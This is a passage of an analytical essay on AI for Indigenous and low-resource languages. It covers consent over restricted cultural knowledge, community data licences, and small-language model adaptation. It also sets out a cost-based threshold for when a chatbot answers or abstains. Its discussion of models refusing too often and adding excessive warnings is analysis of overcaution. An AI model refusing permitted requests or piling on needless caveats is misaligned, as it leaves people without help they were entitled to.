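Much restricted knowledge is already in books and archives. Anderson and colleagues report that one US collection, the National Anthropological Archive, holds 11,400 sound recordings and a million photographs. If a chatbot declined to discuss a ceremony described in a 1900 ethnography, the description would still be public, but readers would find it harder to check what the ethnographer wrote, including any mistakes or evidence of mistreatment.

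Supporters of free inquiry can also point to Indigenous people who grew up away from their communities. Research for Wikimedia Australia found that Indigenous participants distrusted much of what Wikipedia said about them, but many recognised that it could help people reconnect. If chatbots treated everything Indigenous as off limits, these people would lose a source of information that others take for granted. Withholding knowledge also risks setting a precedent, because a rule based only on a group's wish for secrecy would cover documents that churches, governments and companies would prefer chatbots not to repeat.

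The main reply is that publishing material without consent doesn't give others permission to use it. Anderson and colleagues write that collectors almost always recorded Indigenous people without their consent and did not clearly explain who would have access. Kerri Malloy, a scholar of Native American studies, argues in Governing's *The Protection That Tribal Nations’ Data Needs* that an institution's access to material is not the same as a tribe's consent, and that digitising the material doesn't authorise its use in AI. Most people accept this reasoning about medical records, which remain private even after someone leaks them online. The reasoning also partly answers the worry about precedent, because a government that published its own report can't claim that outsiders took it.

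An open licence doesn't settle the matter either. Creative Commons licences let copyright holders give the public permission to use their work, but Creative Commons' *Sharing Indigenous Cultural Heritage Online* (2020) explains that they don't cover Indigenous rights outside copyright. A museum could therefore release a recording under an open licence while the community labels it *TK Community Use Only*. Anderson and colleagues recommend resolving such conflicts through discussion. A museum can reasonably do that, but a program that copies millions of pages can't discuss each one. Janke and colleagues also note that the open licences used on Wikimedia can't be revoked.

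Some researchers and writers already hold back material without giving up their work. *Lighting The Way For Those Not Here* (2026), a study of how technology researchers can help with the crisis of missing and murdered Indigenous people, deliberately left pages in Indigenous languages out of its analysis. Janke and colleagues describe a Māori Wikipedia contributor who realised, while writing about a nineteenth-century chief, that some of what she had found was not hers to share. She asked why her article should be worth less if she left it out.

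An institution can also withhold material from the public while giving the right people better access to it. Christen's *Tribal Archives, Traditional Knowledge, and Local Contexts* (2015) recounts a visit by three women from the Confederated Tribes of Warm Springs to a collection at Washington State University. The Ad Hoc Museum Collective's *Digital Collections and Indigenous Communities* reports that after staff learned more about some of the tapes, the library withdrew them from circulation, digitised them and gave the women copies. A chatbot that simply refuses withholds the knowledge without improving access for the right people.

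The case for withholding is most convincing for a particular song, recording or ritual text that outsiders took without consent. A chatbot that declined to reproduce it would limit its spread, even if determined researchers could still find it. The case against withholding is stronger for general history, public customs and evidence of how a people was treated, because a chatbot that withheld these would do more harm than good.

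### When communities disagree

Between these clearer cases, people disagree about what is restricted. Mager and colleagues cite a controversy over a Hopi dictionary as an example of concern about sharing a language with outsiders, but participants in their own survey generally wanted research to be accessible to speakers. *Differential Access for the Ethical Stewardship of Cultural and Digital Heritage*, by the developers of Mukurtu's hosted service, reports diverse opinions among tribal communities about sharing heritage online.

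Suppose two neighbouring clans have versions of the same story, and one clan tells its version to visitors while the other keeps its version private. A chatbot that refused to tell the story would overrule the first clan, which may want people to hear it. An archive can keep one recording open and the other closed, and a chatbot that retrieved the open recording could name the clan it came from. But a model that had learned both versions during training might mix them, and neither the user nor the developer could tell which details came from the private version.

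## Can community-licensed models replace the choice between silence and guessing?

A clan that trained its own storytelling model could leave the private version of a story out of the training data, so the model would have no private version to reveal. The clan could also choose the spelling, decide who uses the model, and have speakers test it before release. Such a model might answer, with permission, in a language that a commercial chatbot writes badly. But the clan would need terms that outsiders respect, enough text or speech to train on, and people and money to keep the model running.

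### Three licences and their terms

A community licence, written by or for a language community, sets out who may use the community's data or models and for what. The best-known example is the Kaitiakitanga License (*kaitiakitanga* means guardianship) of Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster that the tribes of New Zealand's far north set up more than 30 years ago. The licence has several versions for different tools, including one for Papa Reo, an online service that processes Māori speech and text. Users send material to the service and get results back without receiving a copy of the model.

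Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, people who submit material remain its guardians and decide whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service. A tribe can then have its recordings transcribed without giving up control of them. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) reports that the license forbids using the service for surveillance or tracking, for mining Māori data, for building collections of Māori text or speech, or in any way that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty. Anyone who wants access must first sign a legally binding agreement.

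Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, for another tool that runs on Papa Reo, also bars anyone from using the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. Others need Te Hiku's approval to reuse the licence's wording, which a New Zealand government lab got for its own cultural content. Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* explains that the lab puts the wording inside each image, report or video so that the conditions are harder to lose when someone copies the file.

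The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) sets terms for using African datasets that depend on the user's country. People in developing countries may use, change and share the data for free, but they may share modified versions only under the same licence and only within developing countries. People elsewhere must provide royalties or some other benefit before they use the data. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) suggests that this benefit could be access to computers or an equal role in building the product. Okorie and Omino designed the licence with funding from the Mozilla Foundation and Meta.

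The Esethu licence, from the South African company Lelapa AI and its partners, lets anyone use the data for research and other non-commercial purposes. Companies need a separate contract and must pay a fee, which the licence waives for African companies. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) includes parts of the contract for the first dataset, which is in isiXhosa. The contract requires the partners to spend all proceeds on producing more data in isiXhosa or another African language.

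The table compares these licences with CC BY 4.0, an ordinary open licence from Creative Commons.

| | Kaitiakitanga (Papa Reo) | NOODL | Esethu | CC BY 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | People who sign an agreement | Anyone, on terms that depend on the country | Anyone for research; companies by contract | Anyone |
| For what | Purposes that fit Māori customs and values | Using, changing and sharing data, with limits on where it goes | Non-commercial use; business use by contract | Anything, including business |
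| Price | No fee in the licence | Free in developing countries; royalties or other benefits elsewhere | Free for research and African companies; a fee for others | Free, with credit |
| On breach | The user has broken a signed agreement | Permission ends, but returns if the user corrects the breach within 30 days | As CC BY for research; for companies, depends on the contract | Permission ends, but returns if the user corrects the breach within 30 days of discovering it |

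The penalty for breaching NOODL is thus much the same as for an ordinary open licence. NOODL differs in its price and in requiring outsiders to contact the people who made the data before using it.

The Nwulite Obodo licence's rules on selling products are unclear. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may use the data commercially only outside Africa and the developing world, so they can't sell the results to their own communities. *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, from CIPIT, a Kenyan research centre that helped develop the licence, also says that it limits where people may sell. But Tarkowski (2026), in *An experiment in equitable data licensing*, finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. On the designers' reading, a start-up in Nairobi could not sell a speech recogniser to Kenyans who speak the language it was trained on. That would be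 odd for a licence meant to help African developers, and a start-up would need a lawyer to settle the question.

Defining the favoured users is also difficult. NOODL treats every country outside the World Bank's high-income group as developing, so Chinese AI companies owe nothing. Esethu treats a company as African if it is registered and has its headquarters in Africa, or if its largest shareholding is African. An African subsidiary of a foreign technology giant might qualify under the first test. Neither licence distinguishes Indigenous peoples from others in the region or lets a small community favour its own members over the rest of its country.

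### Training a model on a small amount of data

Training a large model from scratch on one small language is hopeless, because there isn't enough text to learn from. Developers instead take a model that already handles many languages and fine-tune it. A community project would go through roughly these steps:

1. The team tests several existing models in the language and picks the best as its base.
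2. It cleans the text it has, removing duplicates, page numbers and passages in the wrong language, and records where each piece came from.
3. It continues the base model's original training on this text, so the model gets better at predicting the next piece in the language. Mixing in some English or Spanish helps it to keep what it already knows.
4. It trains the model on questions or instructions paired with good answers. Without these, the model tends to continue a question instead of answering it.
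5. Speakers read the answers, mark errors and decide whether the model is good enough to release. Their corrections can go into another round of training.
6. The community decides who gets access, and whether they receive the model itself or only its answers.

Computers can do most of steps 3 and 4, but people have to do step 5, and it is the easiest to skip.

A speech recogniser needs recordings paired with transcripts instead of instructions and answers. For the first Esethu dataset, eight isiXhosa speakers used phones and laptops to record ten hours of themselves reading articles from a government magazine. When some of them read numbers in English, the team asked them to use isiXhosa, so at least half the dataset has numbers in that language. This is a small example of language planning, because the team had to decide whether the data should reflect how people talk now or help to preserve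 an older habit.

Rajab and colleagues used the recordings to fine-tune MMS, a speech model from Meta that covers more than 1,000 languages. The share of words it got wrong fell from 35.6% to 31%. IsiXhosa words are long, and one wrong letter makes a whole word count as an error, so the share of wrong characters was much lower, at 5.2%. The test used 40 minutes of speech from two people, so the result could be different for other speakers. Still, the gain came from less than eight hours of training recordings, an amount many language communities could record.

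### Te Hiku's Māori speech recogniser

Te Hiku has gone much further. According to Te Hiku Media's slides for a 2022 conference, it had by then built a fast Māori speech recogniser, a Māori synthetic voice, software that labels names and parts of speech, and a program that gives instant feedback on pronunciation and can run on the user's device. A pronunciation app, Rongo, uses Papa Reo to process learners' speech. According to the slides, Te Hiku built its own models because big technology companies saw no money in Māori and so did not yet care.

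These are working tools under Māori control, and they are the best evidence that the third option can succeed. Koc reports an impressive 92% accuracy for the recogniser, but this figure is hard to compare with other systems' results without knowing the test recordings, because clear studio speech is much easier to transcribe than a noisy family gathering. The figure also can't be compared with the isiXhosa result, since the two projects used different recordings in different languages.

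Te Hiku's tools are also narrower than a chatbot. A speech recogniser writes down what someone has said, and the speaker can see at once if it is wrong. It does not answer questions such as how much fever medicine to give a child, so its success is weak evidence that a community could run a model that does.

### Microsoft's models for Chichewa and Māori

*BYOL* ("Bring Your Own Language"), published by Microsoft's AI for Good lab in January 2026, comes closer to a chatbot. The lab first sorted languages by how many words they have in FineWeb2, a large collection of web text. It considers up to 5 million words too few to adapt a model directly, and between 5 million and 2 billion enough to try. Māori and Chichewa, a major language of Malawi, fall in the second group. Fewer than 4% of Malawians speak English, so a chatbot that declines to answer in Chichewa is of no use to most of them.

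The lab started with Google's Gemma-3 and trained versions with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters. It used about 433 million tokens of text for Chichewa and 745 million for Māori. A third of the text was web text in the language, a third was English, and a third was machine-translated from English into that language. The lab then trained the models on questions and answers, most of them also machine-translated.

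Training on one language made the models worse at others and damaged their safety training. On one English test of toxic text, where lower is better, the 4-billion-parameter Chichewa model's score rose from 0.35 to 4.79. The lab repaired most of this damage by merging models. Suppose one internal number is 1.0 in the original Gemma, 1.5 in Google's chat version and 2.0 in the Chichewa version. The merged model starts from 1.0 and adds 40% of the chat version's change (0.2) and 60% of the Chichewa version's change (0.6) to reach 1.8. Doing this for every number lowered the toxicity score to 1.44, restored most of the ability in other languages and kept most of the gain in Chichewa. Merging needed no further training, so a small team could copy it cheaply.

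The table gives average scores across 12 tests, out of 100.

| Model | Chichewa | Māori |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 4 billion parameters | 36.9 | 37.0 |
| BYOL, 4 billion | 50.9 | 48.4 |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 44.5 | 42.8 |
| BYOL, 12 billion | 55.5 | 52.3 |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 49.9 | 45.5 |

The smaller adapted model beat a Gemma model almost seven times its size in both languages, which matters to a school or clinic that has to run a model on cheap hardware. The 12-billion-parameter versions roughly tied with GPT-4o when GPT-5-chat chose between their answers to 1,000 reading questions. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and GPT-5-chat chose the answer closer to a reference, which is a poor test of whether a Māori speaker would find the wording natural.

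The averages probably overstate the adapted models' ability. The lab used machine translation to produce ten of the test sets, and the models had trained on a lot of machine-translated text, so familiarity with that style may have raised their scores. Results were more mixed on the tests translated by humans. The 12-billion-parameter Māori model scored 62.8 on reading comprehension, against 50.3 for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, but 52.5 on general knowledge, slightly below Gemma's 54.6. The Chichewa model outscored Gemma on both.

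The cleaning step is more worrying. The lab had a large language model rewrite every web text to make it clearer and expand on the topic. The remaining Chichewa and Māori text came from a translation program, so a machine had rewritten or translated all the target-language text that the models were trained on at this stage. If the rewriting model used an invented Māori word, the new model would have learned it as real. The rewriting also brought little benefit in tests on Chichewa. It raised the average score from 48.8 to 49.4, while adding the translated text raised it from 49.6 to 51.8. A community project could reasonably leave the original text alone and accept a slightly lower score.

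BYOL is a method for adapting models, not an example of community control. Microsoft released the models and code to the public. The paper's acknowledgements list the Government of Nunavut for its help with Inuktitut but include no Māori organisation. A Māori group could still use the method with its own text, reviewers and licence.

### A relay for Inuktitut

Inuktitut had too little text for this approach, so the lab built a translator instead. It trained two small translation models, one for each direction, mainly on debates from Nunavut's legislature, along with children's books and news articles. The lab used GPT-5-chat to help match Inuktitut sentences with their English versions.

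| Translation system | BLEU into English | BLEU into Inuktitut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with five examples | 14.8 | 5.6 |
| Microsoft's existing translator | 29.2 | 11.9 |
| BYOL's translator | 32.8 | 16.3 |

The researchers then asked three OpenAI models general-knowledge questions that people had translated into Inuktitut. The models were far less accurate than they were in English. When the new translator first translated each question into English, accuracy rose by 14.6 points for GPT-4o, 14.4 for GPT-4.1 and 11.5 for GPT-5. A specialised translator can help even a much larger model that processes the language poorly.

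The test covered translation from Inuktitut into English, but not back. The questions were multiple-choice, so the models only had to pick an option, and nobody translated an answer into Inuktitut. The translator scores 16.3 in that direction, far below the 30 that Bansal and colleagues require for usable text, while its score of 32.8 into English passes. It also worked with Inuktitut in Latin letters, and many readers use syllabic characters. The result supports using such a system to understand an Inuktitut speaker's question, but not to write the reply.

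### What a licence can't stop

A licence binds the people who accept it, but someone can scrape a copy of the data from a website without accepting anything. Okorie and Omino concede that once a dataset is public, its owners may be unable to trace people who break the terms or take them to court. They suggest that governments set and enforce a standard for every AI developer that uses other people's data. New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law of this kind, and Kukutai concludes that Māori communities may be the best defence against misuse.

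Meta's speech models for four Indigenous languages of Canada show how little terms of use may achieve. Critics and Meta employees agree that nobody consulted the speakers, but it is less certain that Meta broke the terms on the Scripture recordings it used.

Even a clear breach might not have helped the speakers, because the terms belonged to Faith Comes By Hearing, a religious organisation, which would presumably have to enforce them. Under a community licence, the speakers' community could bring the claim itself. Its members would still have to discover the use, prove that their recordings were in the training data and pay for lawyers, perhaps in another country.

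Microsoft's Māori model shows a different gap in licensing. Te Hiku forbids people to build Māori models with its tools, but Microsoft didn't need them because it could use Māori text from the web. A licence controls only the data it covers, so it matters most when that data is hard to replace. Te Hiku's transcribed recordings are probably much harder to replace than Māori web pages. In a language with almost nothing online, such as Ayapaneco, a licence could give speakers bargaining power.

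It is also legally unclear how far a data licence applies to a model trained on the data. NOODL requires people to share "adapted material" on the same terms, which clearly covers a corrected version of a dataset but may not cover the numbers inside a model trained on it. If it doesn't, a company could meet its obligations for the data and keep the model to itself. Te Hiku avoids the problem by never handing over its data or models, which protects them better than any licence clause.

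### What a community model inherits

A community can control the last stage of training and still depend on a base model that someone else trained on data the community never approved. The isiXhosa recogniser is built on Meta's MMS, and BYOL's Chichewa and Māori models are built on Google's Gemma. Careful consent for ten hours of isiXhosa recordings does not cover the people whose voices were used to train MMS. A project that objects to training without permission should at least disclose which base model it used and what is known about that model's data.

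Refusing every such base would hurt small languages most, because they gain the most from what a model has learned elsewhere. But narrower tools can sometimes do without one. BYOL's Inuktitut translators were trained from scratch, with a vocabulary of only 4,096 tokens, and did better than the general models. GPT-5-chat still prepared some of the training data, and a community would have to decide whether that matters to it.

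Permission also doesn't make a model's answers correct. On human-translated general-knowledge questions, BYOL's 12-billion-parameter model got about a third wrong in Chichewa and nearly half wrong in Māori. It might state a wrong answer in better Māori than before, which would make the error harder to notice. The training recipe includes no separate step to teach the model when to decline. A community model therefore needs the same tests of selective risk and false abstention as any other model, and a licence gives its owners a way to insist on them.

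### Who can afford to run one?

Te Hiku had raised $15 million by the time of its 2022 slides. Conditions in New Zealand are also unusually good, since Māori are around 17% of the population, tribes have considerable economic and political power, and the country is highly digitised. Even so, Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2023) describes a small team that can't respond to every request and gives priority to Indigenous communities. Few Indigenous peoples could gather as much money and expertise, so most would have to share engineers and servers.

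Rajab and colleagues hope that licence fees will pay for growth. They project that their isiXhosa dataset could expand from 10 hours to 893 in a year if monthly income starts at 1% of the original cost and rises by 20% each quarter. But income at that rate would total only about 16% of the original cost over the year, enough for less than two more hours of recordings at the same price per hour. Fees might still support a popular dataset, but a community shouldn't plan its budget around this projection, especially since African companies pay nothing and foreign ones may choose a free dataset.

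Computing can be the smallest part of the work. Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues trained a translation model for an Amazonian language in about 1.3 hours on a single graphics processor (*The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu*, 2026). Its most important training text, a translation of Brazil's constitution, had taken fifteen Indigenous translators two years.

If a community keeps a model on its own server, someone has to repair it, answer complaints and pay for electricity for as long as people use it. If a grant funds this work, speakers may lose a service they rely on when the money runs out. Anyone can keep a downloadable model working, but the community can't withdraw it.

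### The case for openness

IBM's Nheengatu translator is a good argument for publishing data and models. Nheengatu was the common language of the Amazon basin until Portugal banned it in the eighteenth century. It now has 6,000 to 10,000 speakers and has been co-official in the Brazilian municipality of São Gabriel da Cachoeira since 2002, but as of August 2026 Google Translate did not offer it. IBM's researchers in Brazil built a translator but published neither the models nor the data, and they tested it on a private set of sentences, so nobody outside the project can use or check their work.

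Carraro and colleagues assembled about 14,500 matched sentences in Portuguese and Nheengatu and released translation models that anyone can run. They matched the Portuguese and Nheengatu versions of the constitution by article and paragraph number, so a reader can trace any pair back to its place in the law. The matching also revealed mistakes in the printed Nheengatu edition, including a missing block of amendments, so people who depend on that translation can now ask for a corrected one.

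Their results show the value of collecting transcribed conversation. After they added 3,408 pairs to the dataset, about a third of them from transcribed conversation, chrF++ scores rose by 24 to 27 points on spoken language but hardly changed on written text. The final models score 45 to 48 when translating speech into Nheengatu, but only about 32 on articles of the constitution that were not in their training data. A service for everyday conversation might therefore be feasible before one for legal documents, although Carraro and colleagues decline to call any particular score usable. IBM's group had earlier found that such scores could differ substantially from speakers' judgements of usefulness.

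An open project can still leave decisions to the community. Nheengatu has at least four written traditions, and words with more than one spelling make up 70% of the running text in the training data. Carraro and colleagues kept each sentence's original spelling and argue that speakers should choose which spelling the system uses. They also supplied a glossary of terms that the model can receive as suggestions while it translates. On test articles, the share of expected legal terms in the output rose from 51.5% without glossary training to 66.2% with both training and suggestions. A language academy could use this method to promote the terms it prefers without retraining the whole model for every change.

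Latam-GPT is an open model for Latin America, led by Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence. Its developers have worked mainly with Spanish and Portuguese, so it is probably of little use yet to someone who writes in Mixtec. But because the model is open, a university in Oaxaca could adapt it without asking a foreign company for access. A company could also adapt it with Mixtec recordings that nobody had agreed to share.

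Critics of openness object to who benefits from it. Okorie and Omino tell a story, based on conversations with African researchers, in which four friends create data for 20 languages and their funder releases it without restrictions. A large technology company then builds a translation tool that local schools can't afford. The friends still have their data, but they may have lost the chance to build a business because the company reached the market first. Te Hiku makes a similar point about its own tools in the Papa Reo licence, writing that by simply opening access "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally".

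That is a strong reason not to demand openness from a community, but the story leaves out the speakers who might have gained from the giant's tool. If the tool is affordable and works, they get help years earlier than they would have from the friends. Charging foreign companies, as NOODL and Esethu do, is a sensible compromise when the data is valuable enough for them to pay. If the data isn't worth the fee, they may ignore the language, and speakers will again have no service unless someone local has the money to build one.

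The choice between open and controlled release should also depend on what the tool can do. A translator trained on a published constitution can do much good and relatively little harm when anyone can use it, and people with poor internet access need a version they can download. A synthetic voice that sounds like a particular elder is better suited to a controlled service, which the community could shut down if someone misused it. As a middle option, a project can release a model only to people who register and state their purpose. That discourages careless use, though it can't stop a registered user from passing on a copy.

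### Have speakers compared the alternatives?

The most useful comparison would show speakers answers from a licensed community model and a leading commercial one, without saying which is which. None of these projects reports such a comparison. Rajab and colleagues compared versions of Meta's model by counting errors, and Microsoft's lab relied on GPT-5-chat. NOODL had been applied to only one dataset by April 2026, a collection of speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about 5 million speakers. Its contributors chose the licence in workshops, which is good evidence of consent but not of any model's quality.

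Te Hiku could run such a test fairly easily. It could have its own speech recogniser and OpenAI's latest one transcribe 100 recordings that neither had trained on, then ask several Māori speakers to correct both sets of transcripts without knowing which system produced them. The time they spent on corrections would show which system saves more work. A chatbot would need a longer test, with questions written by speakers and separate marks for language, facts and sensible refusals.

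The commercial model might well perform better. The best general models have improved quickly and, like Gemma with Tatar, can pick up languages their makers never claimed to support. A community might still prefer a slightly worse model of its own that kept recordings within the community and used the local spelling. Someone who needs to understand a prescription tonight might reasonably choose the commercial model.

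## What should a system do in a particular case?

Whichever model that person chooses, it has to either answer the question about the prescription or decline. A rule for this only has to compare the benefit of a right answer with the harm of a wrong answer and of declining. Agreeing on the numbers is much harder, and some people would say that permission should not be given a number.

### A threshold for answering

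Let *b* be the benefit of a right answer, *w* the harm from a wrong one, *a* the harm from declining, and *p* the chance that the answer is right. On average, an answer is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*w*, and declining is worth −*a*, so the system should answer when *p* is greater than (*w* − *a*) / (*b* + *w*). This is the same calculation as for the two Mixtec speakers, except that *a* is now the harm from declining instead of the value of the alternative. The values in the table are assumptions.

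| Request | *b* | *w* | *a* | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A message to a relative | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 25% |
| A medicine dose, when a nurse can be reached | 1 | 20 | 1 | about 90% |
| A vocabulary list for learners | 1 | 9 | 0 | 90% |

Suppose someone wants to send birthday wishes to their grandmother in Greenlandic. If the message comes out wrong, she will probably laugh and ask what it meant. A model that gets such messages right one time in three should still try, because its attempts are worth −0.33 on average and declining is worth −0.5.

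In the medicine dose case, a parent whose question is declined has to phone a nurse. If there is no nurse and *a* rises to 10, the threshold drops to 48%, so under the rule a chatbot could give a child's dose even when it is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. But without a nurse, nobody is likely to catch a mistake either, so *w* should also rise. If *w* is 100, the threshold is back up to 89%. An argument from this rule for answering people who have no other help has to adjust both numbers.

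The 90% threshold for the vocabulary list applies to each word. A model that is 90% sure of each of ten words has about a 35% chance of getting all ten right. If four of the words fall below the threshold, the model could give the learner the other six and note that it was unsure of the four it left out.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* reports that OpenAI has proposed a similar scoring method, in which tests penalise wrong answers but not "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point, answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence with a penalty of 1, 75% with a penalty of 3, and 90% with a penalty of 9. The Nigerian test scored refusals as wrong answers, which in effect set the threshold at zero, so guessing could raise a model's score but never lower it.

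### Problems with the numbers

The rule depends on the true chance of being right, but a system has only the model's estimate. Suppose a chatbot reports 95% confidence in a dose. If that is accurate, answering is worth −0.05, which is better than the −1 for calling the nurse. If the chatbot is really right 80% of the time, answering is worth −3.2. The same 15-point error would do no damage with the birthday message, because a model that reported 40% when the truth was 25% would still be at the break-even point. Inflated confidence therefore does the most harm where mistakes are serious, and models' confidence is often inflated outside English. Until someone has tested a model's confidence in a particular language, a developer has no good reason to let it answer requests that require 90% confidence.

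Training a model to apply the rule by itself may not solve this. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, reports that fine-tuning on examples of declining can make models refuse too often. It also reports that researchers disagree about whether a model that learns to abstain in one subject will do so in others.

Setting *w* by the harm to the user alone can also be misleading. The publisher of the false Cree vocabulary books lost nothing when a word was wrong, because the harm fell on the learners who bought them. That puts *w* at zero, and under the rule the system would answer every time. Counting the harm to learners puts *w* back at 9. A large audience doesn't raise the threshold by itself, since it multiplies the benefits as well as the harm. The threshold rises because those readers are less able to spot an error than a fluent speaker,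 and because the text may end up training another model. The First Peoples' Cultural Council, the Endangered Languages Project and Pine also warn that false language information does disproportionate harm where few fluent speakers remain, which is a reason to set *w* higher for Ayapaneco than for Hausa.

The harm from a wrong answer or an abstention also depends on who is asking. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, suggests imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. If the message asks for a list of Cree verbs, most of the 1,000 are probably learners, and one or two may be planning a book. The system should weigh the harm across that whole group.

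Someone also has to set *w*, the penalty for a wrong answer. For the vocabulary list, a developer who sets it at 1 gets a threshold of 50%, and a language teacher who sets it at 99 gets a threshold of 99%. A model that is right 85% of the time would answer under the developer's rule and abstain under the teacher's. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published instructions for model behaviour, ranks the outcomes but doesn't set the penalty. In the October 2025 version, which OpenAI has since revised, every right answer ranks above abstaining, and abstaining ranks above every wrong answer. All three cases in the table fit that ranking, as would any threshold between 0% and 100%. OpenAI does ask for more caution when the stakes are high, but a developer can't work out from the ranking whether a false Cree word is a small mistake or a serious one.

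### If consent comes first

A teacher could object that the developer had no right to set the number. On this view, developers must get consent before weighing benefits against harms, and even a careful calculation that a model would do more good than harm does not replace that consent. The First Peoples' Cultural Council, the Endangered Languages Project and Pine take this position when they ask companies to get consent that is free, prior, informed and "continued".

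The framework that Wen and colleagues propose allows both approaches. It scores each request from 0 to 1 on whether it can be answered, how confident the model is, and how well the answer fits human values. If any score is zero, the system must refuse completely, but a designer can combine scores above zero in other ways, such as a weighted average. If a designer added consent as a condition, a missing agreement would count as zero, and the system would refuse regardless of the other scores. If consent were only one score in an average, high confidence could outweigh a community's objection.

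The threshold rule can also count the lack of consent as a harm. Let *c* be the harm of going ahead without permission, whether the answer is right or wrong. The threshold becomes (*w* + *c* − *a*) / (*b* + *w*). For the birthday message, a *c* of 0.5 raises the threshold from 25% to 50%, and a *c* of 1.5 raises it to 100%, so the system never answers. But if *c* stays at 1.5 and the harm of declining, *a*, rises to 5, the threshold falls below zero and the system always answers. Under this approach, a great enough need can always override an objection. Someone who puts consent first would reply that the company has no right to make that trade on the community's behalf.

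The two approaches give the same advice when a community has approved a model that often gets doses wrong, because consent doesn't make a wrong dose safe. They differ in cases like these:

| Situation | Weighing costs | Consent first |
|---|---|---|
| A company could build a good speech tool from a village's recordings | Build it if the benefits are large enough | Ask the village, and accept a refusal |
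| A model writes good Māori, but no Māori body has agreed to it, and a pupil wants homework help | Answer | Decline until there is an agreement |
| A user asks in summer for a story that its owners tell only in winter | Depends on the cost assigned to telling it | Decline |
| A parent with no other help asks about a sick child, and nobody has agreed to the model | Answer if the model is accurate enough | Decline, unless the rule allows for emergencies |

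Putting consent first is most convincing for the recordings, since the company has time to ask the village, and least convincing for the sick child. A developer could reasonably require consent for collecting data, building and releasing models, and reproducing restricted material, and use the threshold for private questions to a model that already exists. The pupil's case would still be in dispute, because someone who believes a people should decide whether a machine speaks its language will not accept that a model may answer without consent just because it already exists.

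Anthropic uses a similar division for other purposes. Seven "hard constraints", including bans on helping to create mass-casualty weapons and on producing child sexual abuse material, apply regardless of the benefits. Nearly all other decisions depend on weighing considerations. None of the seven constraints concerns a people's consent to the use of its language. Consent is one factor in how much weight a harm should get, but the example given is a user who wants information that could harm only themselves. The values to be weighed also include people's "autonomy and right to self-determination". Even if that phrase covers peoples as well as individuals, a people's authority would be one consideration among many.

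### Between answering and declining

In many cases, a system can do something between answering fully and staying silent. Wen and colleagues treat abstention as a spectrum that runs from mild forms, such as a cautious answer with a disclaimer, to flat refusal. The options in between differ in what they require of the model, the user and the community.

When a system warns a user, it should do so in both the user's language and a dominant one, such as Greenlandic and Danish. The model may garble a Greenlandic warning as well as the answer, so a speaker should write the warning once and the system should show it unchanged. The Danish version helps a relative who reads the message later.

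A warning lowers the threshold for answering only if people act on it. Suppose a warning on the vocabulary list makes enough learners check the words to reduce the harm from an error from 9 to 4, while the doubt it creates reduces the value of a right word from 1 to 0.8. The system should then give a word with a warning when it is 83% to 96% sure, and without one when it is more than 96% sure. If learners ignore the warning, the harm from an error stays at 9 and the threshold stays at 90%.

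The Indonesian survey gives a reason to expect many people to ignore a warning, since most respondents knew that language tools make mistakes but fewer than half regularly checked the answers. The survey did not test any warnings, so it can't show how much a well-written one would help. Ghanaian farmers said they trusted advice more when an officer had checked it, which suggests that people do respond to specific information about reliability. But the farmers reported only how much they trusted the advice, so we don't know what they would have done with unchecked advice.

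A specific warning is probably more useful than a general one. If the system says "I am not sure of the number in the second sentence", the parent knows what to ask the nurse. OpenAI advises its models to express uncertainty when the uncertainty should affect what the user does, and suggests placing the caveat near the doubtful part. Anthropic lists excessive warnings among the faults it wants Claude to avoid. A developer could test this by showing specific warnings to some users and general ones to others, putting a few known errors in harmless answers, and counting how many users catch them.

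*BYOL* warns that when a system translates a question, answers it and translates the answer back, translation errors carry over into the final answer. Suppose the system translates the question correctly 90% of the time, answers it correctly 95% of the time and translates the answer back correctly 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the parent gets a correct answer only 68% of the time. That is accurate enough for the birthday message but not nearly accurate enough for the medicine dose.

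A relay can partly check its own translation by translating its reply back into English and comparing the two English versions. *BYOL* uses this method to compare existing translators, with 1,250 English sentences on 25 subjects, because a translator can be good at one subject and poor at another. A chatbot could do the same with each reply and withhold those that came back changed. A reply that comes back unchanged may still be badly translated, because a translator that invents a word may also translate the invention back correctly. The relay could also use a language other than English, and Danish would be a sensible choice for Greenlandic, given the matched legal texts.

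**Understanding without writing.** If the parent reads Danish, the system can skip the last translation and reply in Danish. In the same example, this raises the chance of a correct answer from 68% to about 86%. This option suits models that read a language much better than they write it, as many do. The system should also repeat the question in Danish so that the parent can correct it. In a comparable example from OpenAI, a user sends a blurred photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should say that it can't read the label and ask for the name, rather than guess or simply refuse. A system should respond the same way to a Greenlandic message it only half understands. Replying in Danish doesn't help someone who reads only Greenlandic, and it repeats the inequality that Mixtec speakers object to.

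**Looking words up.** For single words, a system can search a community dictionary and name it as the source. A chatbot connected to a reliable Plains Cree dictionary would have translated *amisk* as "beaver" instead of "time", and a learner could have checked the entry. OpenAI gives similar guidance for checksums, which are codes calculated from text. Its model may recite the well-known checksum for "hello" from memory, but should send the user to a dedicated tool for one it hasn't memorised. The dictionary's owners would have to agree to the connection, and they could keep some entries private. Dictionaries can't replace a language model, because they seldom list every form of a Cree verb and may not include a Greenlandic word that expresses a whole clause.

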